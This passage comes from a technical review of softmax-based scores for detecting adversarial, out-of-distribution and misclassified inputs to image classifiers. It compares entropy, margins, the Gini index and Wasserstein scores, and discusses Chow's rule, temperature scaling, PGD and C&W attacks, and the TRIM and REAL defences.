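| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 51.7% | 55.4% | 53.0% |

Class-specific weights made a large difference only on ImageNet, where calibration alone gave the Gini index most of the same improvement. The ImageNet classifier was initially badly calibrated, with an average gap of 41 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. After calibration, REL-U's advantage was only 2.4 points.

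REL-U looked better when Dadalto and colleagues also tuned the temperature and a small change to each image. For a ResNet-34 with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, it accepted 32.7% of errors, compared with 34.9% for DOCTOR and 42.9% for max-softmax. DOCTOR was tuned similarly but has no class-specific weights, so most of the gain over max-softmax did not depend on them. The three methods had similar AUROCs.

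### Attacks that end in a similar class

Costs based on class similarity can make an attack harder to detect, because attacks that accept any wrong class often end in a similar one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs with PGD and C&W and checked whether the altered images also fooled other networks. Using seven networks, they collected 289,244 successful cases. In 71% of these, the wrong class was among the network's top five for the unaltered photograph.

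Of the cases that began with a dog or another canine, 84.6% ended in a different canine class, although canines make up only 130 of the 1,000 classes. The figure was 71.4% for birds, which have 59 classes, and 44.3% for hoofed mammals, which have 17. PGD could change each colour value by up to 38 on a 0–255 scale, far more than in most of the tests described earlier. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where attacks often made models confuse cats and dogs but rarely animals and vehicles.

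Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a malamute as a husky, with malamute as the runner-up, as in A. The Wasserstein distance to husky is 0.144. A clean photograph with a top probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20 spread over unrelated classes has a distance of 0.20, so it looks more suspicious than the attacked image by the Wasserstein score. Max-softmax ranks the two correctly, because the attacked image's top probability is only 0.60. Ozbulak and colleagues recorded the predicted classes but not how the probability was divided, so we can't tell from their results how often this reversal happens.

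The same costs could help detect an attack that targets a particular, unrelated class. If the attacker changes the prediction from husky to lorry and stops near the decision boundary, husky may remain the runner-up, in which case the distance to lorry will be high. The distance will be low for a clean photograph that the classifier divides between husky and malamute. Similarity costs are therefore useful for detection if the classifier splits probability between unrelated classes more often for attacked images than for clean ones.

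A designer might reasonably care less about attacks that only change the predicted breed of a dog. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such changes should count as successful attacks. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) proposes a measure that counts a changed label only if the two classes differ enough in meaning. However, an attack with a low Wasserstein score can still be harmful. If an attacker makes a traffic-sign classifier 99% confident in the wrong sign, the expected cost calculated from its softmax output is close to zero, however dangerous the mistake would be on the road.

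### WOOD

Wang and colleagues designed WOOD to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not attacks. Its score is the Wasserstein distance from the softmax output to the nearest point mass. They trained the classifier to give high scores to outliers by minimising this loss:

loss = average cross-entropy on ordinary images − β × average Wasserstein score on outliers

The cross-entropy term raises the probability of the true class on ordinary images, and the Wasserstein term pushes the outputs for outliers, which need no class labels, towards a uniform distribution. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1, with 50 ordinary images and 10 outliers in each training batch.

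They tried two sets of costs. The "binary" costs are 1 between any two different classes, which makes the score 1 − p_(1), equivalent to max-softmax. The "dynamic" costs depend on the softmax output. Each unit of probability from class j has a cost of 1 − p_j wherever it goes, even if it stays in place. The total is p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_K(1 − p_K), the Gini index. Neither set of costs uses information about which classes are alike.

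Wang and colleagues recommend the dynamic costs for problems with many classes because their transport solver ran about nine times faster with those costs on CIFAR-10. But with the formulas above, neither score needs a solver, and each takes only one pass through the K probabilities.

The results below are AUROCs for telling outliers from ordinary images. ODIN rescales the softmax output and slightly alters the input, and the Mahalanobis detector measures distances between feature vectors.

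| Ordinary images | Outliers | ODIN | Mahalanobis | WOOD, binary | WOOD, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 74.1% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 89.1% | 96.9% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.2% | 93.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 99.1% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 97.5% | 89.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |

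These results are excellent, but they support the training method rather than a new score, because the binary version detects outliers by max-softmax and does about as well as the dynamic one. The comparison also seems to favour WOOD. The training command in Wang and colleagues' released code names a single outlier dataset, which suggests that the classifier trained on the same kind of outliers it later had to detect. All the classifiers in the table had only ten classes.

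*Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (Gao, He and Pu, 2025) also applies a Wasserstein distance to the softmax output, but without class costs. The method normalises the features, logits and softmax probabilities, measures how far each vector is from a mean vector and from a vector of zeros, and combines the smaller distances. A vector of zeros is not a probability distribution, so this is not the transport problem defined above.

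On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the new detector had an average out-of-distribution AUROC of 80.0%, compared with 78.6% for max-softmax. GEN, which needs only the softmax output, also reached 80.0%. Across the four combinations of network and dataset, the average AUROCs of GEN and the new detector never differed by more than 0.12 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, though, the new detector had fewer false positives at a 95% true positive rate. With a ResNet-18, its false positive rate was 34.5%, compared with 41.7% for GEN.

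### Evidence on adversarial inputs

No published work appears to test a Wasserstein score with unequal class costs on the softmax outputs of adversarial inputs. Some attack detectors use Wasserstein distances on other data. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) uses a network whose hidden layers give different outputs each time it runs on the same image. The method compares these outputs with those for training images in the predicted class, then trains a second classifier on the distances. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) compares graph statistics for clean and adversarial inputs. Neither method measures the cost of confusing one class with another.

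Wasserstein distances can also define the attacker's budget. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, limited how far an attack could move brightness between pixels. Attacks with a budget equivalent to moving 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers to 3%. The costs here are distances between pixels, so the result doesn't show whether class costs help a detector.

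*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) offers indirect evidence that relations between classes can help. Its model predicts several embeddings of the label and uses them to decide whether to reject an input. The model detected 62.04% of adversarial images produced by one-step fast sign attacks on a different network, compared with 43.88% for an ensemble of networks. But it also rejected more clean images (15.16% compared with 11.69%), so a stricter threshold may explain part of the difference.

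## Why the scores agree with two classes and can disagree with many

Scores that use class templates or class costs depend on which classes receive the probability, while the other scores depend only on the sizes of the K probabilities. With two classes, the larger probability determines the smaller one, and these other scores all rank inputs the same way. With three or more, the top probability no longer determines the rest, so they can disagree.

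### Two classes

Let t stand for p_(1), the larger of the two probabilities. The smaller is 1 − t, and t lies between 0.5 and 1. Each score then becomes a function of t alone:

| Score | Value with two classes | As t goes from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | t | rises from 0.5 to 1 |
| Probability margin | 2t − 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Logit margin | log(t/(1 − t)) | rises from 0 without limit |
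| Entropy | −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) | falls from 0.69 to 0 |
| KL(p‖u) | log 2 − entropy | rises from 0 to 0.69 |
| KL(u‖p) | −½ log(t(1 − t)) − log 2 | rises from 0 without limit |
| Gini index | 2t(1 − t) | falls from 0.5 to 0 |

Max-softmax and both margins rise with t. The slope of entropy is log((1 − t)/t), which is negative when t is above 0.5, so entropy falls and KL(p‖u) rises. The product t(1 − t) has slope 1 − 2t, which is also negative, so the Gini index falls. KL(u‖p) rises because it contains minus the logarithm of the same product.

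Under all seven scores, an input with a smaller t is more suspicious, and two inputs tie only if they have the same t. The scores therefore give the same ranking and the same AUROC, whatever the attack.

*Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) uses such scores to choose training examples for two-class models. It notes that max-softmax, the margin and entropy perform identically there, and implements only max-softmax. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates entropy as log 2 minus half the squared probability margin. This approximation is accurate to three decimal places at t = 0.60, but at t = 0.99 it gives 0.21 when the true entropy is 0.06. The Gini index, 2t(1 − t), is exactly half of 1 minus the squared margin.

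If a paper reports different AUROCs for these scores on a two-class problem, the difference must come from the calculation. The DOCTOR results for IMDb film reviews show a small gap between the Gini index and max-softmax, which is an example if the classifier had the usual two labels, positive and negative. Rounding can create such differences. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17, so max-softmax gives the same score to inputs that the logit margin can still separate.

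KL matching can disagree with max-softmax even with two classes. Suppose clean cat images have an average output of 0.99 for cat, and clean dog images have an average output of 0.70 for dog. An output with a max-softmax of 0.70 then has a KL-matching score of 0 if the predicted class is dog and 0.34 if it is cat.

### How far the scores can vary at a given confidence

Suppose there are three or more classes and p_(1) is at least 0.5. The other K − 1 classes can share the remaining 1 − p_(1) in any way, because even the whole remainder could not exceed p_(1). The two extremes are an even split and the whole remainder going to one class.

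For entropy, the width of the range follows from the formula H(p) = h(p_(1)) + (1 − p_(1)) × N(p), where N(p) is the non-maximal entropy. N(p) is 0 if the runner-up has the whole remainder and log(K − 1) if the split is even. Entropy can therefore vary by (1 − p_(1)) log(K − 1). (Softmax never gives a class exactly zero, so real outputs can approach the lower end but not reach it.)

The upper end of the range is the same expression as in Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain a quantity can remain when we can guess it with a given error rate. *Quantum information theory* proves the inequality by splitting the uncertainty in the same way, into whether the guess is wrong and, if it is, which of the other K − 1 values is right. *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's Conditional Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders* (2017) derives limits of this kind for a family of entropies that includes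 collision entropy, which ranks inputs as the Gini index does.

For a fixed p_(1), p_(2) can be anything from (1 − p_(1))/(K − 1) to 1 − p_(1), so the probability margin can vary by the difference between these bounds. The sum of the squares of the remaining probabilities lies between (1 − p_(1))²/(K − 1) and (1 − p_(1))², which gives the range of the Gini index.

| Score | Width of the range | p_(1) = 0.60, 10 classes | p_(1) = 0.60, 1,000 classes | p_(1) = 0.99, 1,000 classes |
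|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | (1 − p_(1)) log(K − 1) | 0.88 | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| Probability margin | (1 − p_(1))(K − 2)/(K − 1) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Gini index | (1 − p_(1))²(K − 2)/(K − 1) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Logit margin | log(K − 1) | 2.20 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

All these widths are zero when K = 2. Going from ten classes to a thousand triples the range of entropy but only slightly widens the ranges of the probability margin and the Gini index, which are already at 89% of their maximum width with ten classes.

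The wide range of entropy can produce odd rankings. With a thousand classes, an output with a top probability of 0.93 and the rest split evenly has an entropy of 0.74. An exact tie between two classes, with zero probability on the others, has an entropy of only 0.69. The 93% prediction is therefore more suspicious by entropy than the tie. With ten classes, the same reversal happens at a top probability of 0.86.

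Entropy can disagree with max-softmax much less when confidence is high. With a thousand classes, any output with a top probability of 0.99 or more has lower entropy than any output with a top probability of 0.97 or less, however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If an attack produces outputs above 0.99 and the clean outputs lie below 0.97, entropy ranks every pair of attacked and clean inputs wrongly, just as max-softmax does. The division of the remaining probability can still change how entropy orders outputs that are all very confident, which matters if most clean and attacked inputs are in that group.

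The extra classes therefore affect entropy, the probability margin and the Gini index mainly when confidence is low. The range of the logit margin does not depend on confidence, and KL(u‖p) has no upper limit at any confidence. But for a confident output, both scores depend on ratios between very small probabilities.

When p_(1) is below 0.5, the runner-up can no longer hold all the remaining probability. If p_(1) is 0.30, the lowest possible entropy is 1.31, from the output (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10). The range of possible entropies is then 0.84 wide with ten classes and 4.13 wide with a thousand. The range shrinks to zero as p_(1) approaches 1/K, where all classes must be equally likely. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) pairs Fano's upper limit with Kovalevskij's lower limit, which applies to averages over many outputs.

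### Opposite rankings of A and B

Outputs A and B have the same top probability but divide the remaining 0.40 differently. The table lists their scores and those of C.

| Score | A | B | C | More suspicious of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | tie |
| Probability margin | 0.28 | 0.556 | 0.989 | A |
| Logit margin | 0.63 | 2.60 | 6.79 | A |
| Entropy | 1.04 | 1.55 | 0.08 | B |
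| KL(p‖u) | 1.26 | 0.75 | 2.22 | B |
| KL(u‖p) | 1.55 | 0.55 | 3.82 | B |
| Gini index | 0.537 | 0.622 | 0.020 | B |
| Non-maximal entropy | 0.92 | 2.20 | 2.20 | A |

Margin and entropy disagree systematically. Moving probability from the unlikely classes to the runner-up reduces the margin, which makes the output more suspicious, but it also reduces the entropy, which makes the output less suspicious. With three classes and a fixed top probability, the two scores rank outputs in exactly opposite orders, because the runner-up's probability determines both.

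A detector can therefore use more of the output in different ways, and the best choice depends on the expected attacks. A margin is better for attacks that end in outputs like A, while entropy or the Gini index is better for those that end in outputs like B. Flagging an input if either kind of score is suspicious would cover both cases, but it would also add together most of their false alarms. None of these options helps against attacks that end in outputs like C, which is the least suspicious of the three by every score in the table except the non-maximal entropy.

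### Chow's rule and its premises

For natural errors, a classical argument based on the rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) implies that A and B should get the same score. Suppose a classifier may answer or decline, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and 0.3 for declining. If the softmax probabilities are right, the answer k is wrong with probability 1 − p_k. The best answer is then the top class, with an expected loss of 1 − p_(1), and the classifier should decline if this is more than 0.3. It should decline on A and B, where the expected loss from answering is 0.40, and answer on C, where it is 0.01.

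Declining the inputs with the lowest top probability gives the fewest expected errors of any rule that declines equally often. Suppose another rule answers an input with a top probability of 0.6 and declines one with 0.8. Swapping the two decisions leaves the number of declined inputs unchanged and reduces the expected errors on this pair from 0.4 to 0.2.

The argument assumes that the softmax probabilities are correct, that all errors are equally bad, and that the inputs come from the natural data distribution.

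If the probabilities are wrong, one threshold on the top probability may not be the best rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class in this case, and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images. Suppose a classifier that gives its top class a probability of 0.80 is right 70% of the time when that class is "cat" and 90% of the time when it is "dog". The threshold for accepting "cat" should then be higher than the one for "dog".

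Errors in the small probabilities can also spoil the ranking. Cattelan and Silva describe classifiers that give too much probability to the least likely classes, which lowers max-softmax but leaves the logit margin unchanged. For one ImageNet classifier, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the AUROC for detecting natural errors was 86.0% for the logit margin, 77.3% for max-softmax and 68.9% for entropy. For another, VGG16, max-softmax was best at 86.6%, with entropy at 85.6% and the logit margin at 84.8%. Entropy, which uses the most classes of the three scores, did worse than max-softmax on both networks.

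The assumption that the network's probabilities are correct no longer holds when an attack succeeds. If a network assigns "gibbon" a probability of 0.99 for an altered photograph of a panda, the chance of error is close to 1 rather than the 0.01 that correct probabilities would give.

The assumption that all errors are equally harmful describes the user's priorities, so an attack need not violate it. However, an attacker can aim for the most harmful errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to decline when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

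Entropy and the Gini index are also optimal for particular losses. Suppose the user needs the whole vector of probabilities, and those probabilities are right. If the loss is −log p_k when the true class is k, the expected loss is the entropy. If the loss is the squared distance between the vector and the one-hot vector for the true class, the expected loss is the Gini index. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the logarithmic case to wrong probabilities, where the optimal rule compares the KL divergence between the estimated and true probabilities with a threshold that varies from input to input. A detector cannot apply that rule because the true probabilities are unknown.

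The margins have no such justification when there are three or more classes. If the probabilities are right and the classifier should decline to answer on two outputs, it should also decline on their average, because each answer's expected loss there is the average of its expected losses on the two outputs. A margin threshold can violate this. The outputs (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.50, 0, 0.50) both have a probability margin of 0, but their average, (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), has a margin of 0.25. A detector that flags margins below 0.1 would flag both outputs and pass their average. Using a margin therefore has to be justified by errors in the softmax probabilities or by some other aim, such as finding inputs near a decision boundary.

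The premise of a natural data distribution matters because a classifier can be reliable on average but unreliable on a particular group of inputs. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets in which a label tends to occur with an irrelevant feature. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients.

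Declining to answer on low-confidence inputs raised the average accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the groups were defined by hair colour and gender, it lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. Within that group, the more confident the classifier was, the more likely it was to be wrong. With two classes, all scores computed from the sizes of the probabilities rank inputs identically, so using a different one could not have helped. Jones and colleagues instead changed the training to make accuracy more equal across groups, after which declining helped every group.

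Nobody had altered those images. An attacker breaks the premise by searching for inputs on which the classifier is confident and wrong. Even if a classifier is right on exactly 99% of the natural inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.99, we can't infer from this how often it is right on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

Because two premises fail, Chow's rule no longer shows that max-softmax is the best score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best score for telling attacked inputs from clean ones is the softmax output's probability density under the attack divided by its density for clean inputs. This ratio can depend on all K probabilities, and it changes with the attack.

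### How temperature changes the ranking

Dividing all the logits by a temperature T before softmax changes how much the smaller probabilities affect a score. A detector that has access only to the softmax output can do the same by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Temperature scaling divides every input's logit margin by the temperature T, so the ranking by margin stays the same, as Cattelan and Silva note. With two classes, the other scores are functions of the logit margin, so their rankings stay the same too, but with more classes their rankings can change.

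| Temperature | Max-softmax, A | Max-softmax, B | Entropy, A | Entropy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.86 | 2.16 |

At a temperature of 0.5, A is more suspicious by both max-softmax and entropy, as it is by the margins. At a temperature of 2, B is more suspicious by both scores. Temperature can therefore change the ranking more than the choice between the two scores does.

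To see what happens at low temperatures, let m be the logit margin before scaling. The ratio (1 − p_(1))/p_(1) is the sum of exp(−(gap to the top logit)/T) over the other K − 1 classes. The runner-up contributes exp(−m/T), and no other class contributes more, so:

m − T log(K − 1) ≤ T log(p_(1)/(1 − p_(1))) ≤ m

The quantity in the middle ranks inputs in the same order as max-softmax. Therefore, if the logit margins of two inputs differ by more than T log(K − 1), max-softmax ranks them in the same order as the logit margin does. With a thousand classes, the required difference is 6.91 at a temperature of 1 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.01. As T approaches zero, the ranking by max-softmax approaches the ranking by logit margin. The rankings by entropy and the Gini index do too, because the runner-up's probability eventually exceeds the combined probability of all the less likely classes.

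At ordinary temperatures, the less likely classes can have a large combined effect. On EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet network, Cattelan and Silva found that the classes ranked 100th and below together contributed about twice as much to the sum as the second-ranked class did. A lower temperature, which they chose to improve error detection, cut their combined contribution to 0.5% of the second-ranked class's.

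At high temperatures, all the probabilities approach 1/K, and the small differences between them are proportional to the logits:

p_k ≈ 1/K + (z_k − mean(z))/(KT)

Max-softmax then ranks inputs by the top logit minus the mean logit, which is 3.34 for A, 2.34 for B and 6.11 for C. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, derives an equivalent result using the average gap between the top logit and the others. It also subtracts the average squared gap divided by 2T as a correction for moderate temperatures.

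The correction explains why high temperatures helped ODIN detect unfamiliar images. Familiar images tended to have larger average gaps, which raised their max-softmax scores. But among images with the same average gap, familiar ones tended to have more widely spread logits. For a picture of a dog, for example, the cat logit was close to the top logit and the truck logit far below it. This spread made the squared gaps larger, which lowered the scores of familiar images. Raising the temperature removed this effect, and the improvement levelled off above about 100.

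Entropy behaves differently at high temperatures:

H(p) ≈ log K − variance(z)/(2T²)

Low variance is then suspicious, and all K logits count equally. The variance is 2.31 for A, 0.61 for B and 4.15 for C. At high temperatures, the Gini index and both KL divergences from uniform also rank inputs by the variance.

Max-softmax and entropy can still disagree in this high-temperature limit. Suppose one ten-class output has two logits of 10 and eight of 0, while another has one logit of 10 and nine of 0. The top logit exceeds the mean by 8 in the first output and by 9 in the second, so max-softmax ranks the first as more suspicious. But the logits have a variance of 16 in the first and 9 in the second, so entropy ranks the first as safer, even though its top two classes are tied and the second has a clear winner.

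## How attacks shape the softmax output

The best score depends on whether attacks end in outputs like A, B or C, and that depends largely on the attacker's goal and when the attacker stops.

### Where attacks stop

Some attacks look for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. This change brings the image to a decision boundary, where the top two classes are equally probable. Neither can have a probability above 0.5, so the entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Just past the boundary, the output often looks like A, with the true class as the runner-up.

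Other attacks, such as PGD, keep raising the classifier's loss until they reach their step limit. The loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. The probability tends to collect on one wrong class, although spreading it evenly over all of them could raise the loss just as far, since the loss depends only on p_y. This may be because the derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit z_k is p_k, so the logit of the most probable wrong class rises fastest. Suppose the true class has fallen to 0.10, one wrong class has 0.80 and eight others have 0.0125 each. The steepest step in the logits raises the leading wrong class's logit 64 times as much as each of the other eight. The gap grows with every step, and the output approaches C. A real network cannot move its logits independently, so this does not always happen.

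PGD is a white-box attack, which means it uses the classifier's gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, so they often find a successful change by trial and error. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attack on classifiers that separate real photographs from AI-generated images. Successful white-box attacks tended to produce outputs with lower entropy than clean images did, while two black-box attacks, Pixle and Square, often produced higher entropy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that black-box attacks push images towards the decision boundary, while white-box attacks use the gradients to suppress the true class.

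These classifiers have only two classes, so every output near the boundary has high entropy. The measurements can't show whether a black-box attack on a thousand-class problem would leave two classes nearly tied, as in A, or spread the probability across many classes, as in B. The margin would be the better score in the first case and entropy in the second.

### Confidence grows with the budget

Kalita and Singh ran PGD on their fourteen CIFAR-10 networks at three budgets. The second row of the table, calculated from the first, shows the result for a detector that treats high max-softmax as suspicious. The last two scores use the network's feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images, and feature drift measures how far the vector moves under six mild image changes.

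| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax, low values suspicious | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Max-softmax, high values suspicious | 63.0% | 89.5% | 97.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Feature drift | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

At the largest budget, the classifier is so confident on attacked images that a detector set to flag high confidence can identify them from this alone. At the smallest budget, its confidence on attacked images overlaps heavily with its confidence on clean ones, and flagging either high or low confidence works poorly. A weaker attack can therefore be harder to detect from the softmax output than a stronger one. The feature vectors remain useful for detection at every budget.

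Max-softmax is also misleading within the set of attacked images. In a separate test on four of the networks at 4/255, PGD changed the prediction for 98% of images, and max-softmax had an AUROC of only 10% for telling the remaining correct predictions from the wrong ones. A failed attack can still move an image towards the decision boundary and lower the network's confidence, while a successful one may move it far past the boundary, where confidence is high again. In that case, a detector that flags low confidence mainly catches failed attacks.

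A model can remain confident about an adversarial image when the image is changed further. Li and colleagues slid a mask across images from nine attacks and compared the entropy of the softmax outputs. For four of the attacks, including PGD and the repeated fast sign attack, the entropy distributions were close to those of clean images.

However, the same attack can produce outputs of different shapes. C&W and EAD both let the attacker choose how far ahead the wrong class should be. *DNNShield* (2022) shows this with several altered versions of one image, and measures confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the largest logit exceeds the mean. A version with a confidence of 4.18 needed little distortion. Raising the confidence to 12 needed more, but people still could not see the change. Beyond 12, the distortion grew sharply. An attacker can therefore choose, within limits,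 between an output like A and one like C.

### The low-entropy tendency

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, propose low entropy as a common property of adversarial inputs. One of the two observations they base this on comes from PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error rate on clean images rises with entropy, so a low-entropy prediction is usually right, but the error rate on attacked images is high even when the entropy is very low.

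Stronger attacks also produce softmax outputs with lower entropy. Ma and colleagues measured attack strength by the classification loss and found that it correlated negatively with entropy on all three datasets, using seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and C&W.

Part of that correlation follows from arithmetic. Merging all the classes except the true one cannot raise the entropy, so H(p) is at least h(p_y), the entropy of a two-way split between the true class and the rest. At a loss of 0.69, p_y is 0.50 and the entropy is at least 0.69. At a loss of 6.9, p_y is 0.001 and the minimum falls to 0.008. Very low entropy is therefore possible for a strong attack but not for one that barely succeeds. The rest of the correlation is empirical, because the wrong classes could share the probability and keep the entropy high, but usually don't.

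Exceptions to this tendency matter most when there are many classes. Ma and colleagues found that C&W and DeepFool, which make subtle changes, produce entropies closer to those of clean images than other attacks do. On CIFAR-100, clean images and these attacks overlapped so much that thresholds passed most of the attacked images as clean. The CIFAR-100 classifier had an accuracy of only about 66% on clean images. When a classifier often gives similar classes nearly equal probabilities, a near tie is not unusual enough to reveal an attack.

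Ma and colleagues use the tendency to repair images rather than reject them. Their method, REAL, first alters a suspect image to raise its entropy, which moves it back towards the decision boundary, and then lowers the entropy so that the image falls clearly within one class. Entropy does not indicate which class is right, so a second task guides both steps. In one version, this task requires the classifier to give the same prediction for the image and a transformed copy, such as a rotated one.

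The second task contributes the most. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18. The full method also adjusts the weight of the entropy steps and repeats the repair when necessary.

| Repair method | Clean images | After PGD, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 0.2% |
| Entropy steps alone | 44.7% | 23.5% |
| Consistency with a transformed copy | 84.1% | 51.4% |
| Both | 84.2% | 54.4% |
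| Full method | 78.8% | 62.4% |

REAL also needs a detector, because repairing clean images can damage them. The detector passes an image as clean only if the image's entropy and its loss on the second task are both below the averages for clean images. Low entropy therefore helps an image pass, even though REAL starts from the observation that attacked images have low entropy. Only the loss on the second task can catch an attack that produces a confident prediction. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector classified between 82.6% and 88.4% of images correctly, with almost equal accuracy against PGD and DeepFool. Those two attacks tend to produce very different entropies, so the similar accuracy may come mainly from the second task.

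### Two thresholds instead of one

If some attacks leave too little confidence and others too much, a detector can accept an input only when its score lies between a lower and an upper threshold. Suppose the top probability for clean images always lies between 0.90 and 0.999, while half the attacked images score 0.55 and the other half 0.99999. The AUROC of max-softmax is then exactly 50%, the same as random guessing, but thresholds at 0.90 and 0.999 separate clean from attacked images perfectly.

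The AUROC does not capture this because it is computed with one threshold at a time. A two-sided rule on the same score is a different detector, equivalent to a single threshold on a new score, such as the distance from the middle of the clean range, which ranks inputs differently from max-softmax. The two-sided rule works with any number of classes, including two.

The second threshold adds false alarms, so a designer who accepts a 5% false positive rate might allow 2.5% at each end. The detector is then less sensitive to each kind of attack than a one-sided rule that allows all 5% at the correct end. However, the one-sided rule requires the designer to know the attack. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* acknowledges that its own reversed test relied on knowing that PGD had made the attacked network very confident. The two-sided rule doesn't need that knowledge,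 but it misses attacked images whose scores fall inside the clean range, as many do for PGD at a budget of 2/255.

### TRIM

Zhang and colleagues built a two-sided rule into a defence called TRIM. They wanted a method without extra training because adversarial training had failed on their task, mostly leaving the classifiers at around 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. TRIM works in two stages:

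1. Compute the entropy of the classifier's output. If it is below the lower limit or above the upper limit, reverse the prediction from real to fake or from fake to real, and stop.
2. Otherwise, blur, crop and flip the image, run the classifier on this "denoised" copy, and compute KL(p‖p′) between the original output p and the new output p′. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, reverse the prediction. If not, keep it.

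With two classes, detecting a wrong answer also reveals the right one. With a thousand classes, the same alarm would leave 999 possible answers.

Using entropy instead of the logit margin makes no mathematical difference in the first stage, because with two classes any limits on entropy translate into limits on the margin. The table gives the equivalent limits for three of the four classifiers, assuming natural logarithms. CNNSpot detects traces that image generators leave, UnivFD uses features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and NPR uses relations between neighbouring pixels.

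| Classifier | Entropy limits | Top probability at the upper entropy limit | Equivalent limits on the logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1 | 0.98 | 3.9 to 38 |
| UnivFD | 10⁻⁶ to 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.9 to 17 |
| NPR | 10⁻²⁵ to 0.1 | 0.98 | 3.9 to 62 |

For CNNSpot, TRIM reverses any prediction with a top probability below 0.98 or a logit margin above 38. Entropy's only practical advantage over max-softmax here is that it can still use the tiny probability of the other class after the top probability has rounded to 1.

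The second stage also gains little from the full softmax output. CNNSpot's original prediction reaches this stage only if its top probability is at least 0.98, so KL(p‖p′) is close to −log of the probability that CNNSpot gives the same class on the denoised copy. With the threshold of 1 that Zhang and colleagues chose, TRIM reverses the prediction once this probability falls below roughly a third. By then, CNNSpot already favours the other class for the denoised copy, so the test is close to checking whether denoising changed the label.

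Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the divergence. They argue that denoising removes information connected to the wrong prediction, and that KL(p‖p′) is an upper bound on the amount removed. A large upper bound does not prove that much information was removed, so the support for the method comes from its empirical results.

The next table shows accuracy with and without TRIM. The fourth classifier, FreqNet, uses high-frequency patterns. The ProGAN dataset contains real photographs and images from one generator, while GenImage has images from eight generators. The last two columns are averages over six attacks: PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, FAB, Square and StealthDiffusion, which was designed for this task.

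| Classifier and data | Clean, undefended | Clean, TRIM | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9% | 98.9% | 3.1% | 94.6% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8% | 98.2% | 10.1% | 94.7% |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.8% | 93.5% | 16.4% | 81.1% |
| NPR, ProGAN | 95.7% | 92.2% | 8.6% | 97.6% |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.5% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 86.7% |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.8% | 85.2% | 8.0% | 83.9% |
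| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8% | 85.7% | 16.0% | 71.7% |
| NPR, GenImage | 95.4% | 92.0% | 6.9% | 93.5% |

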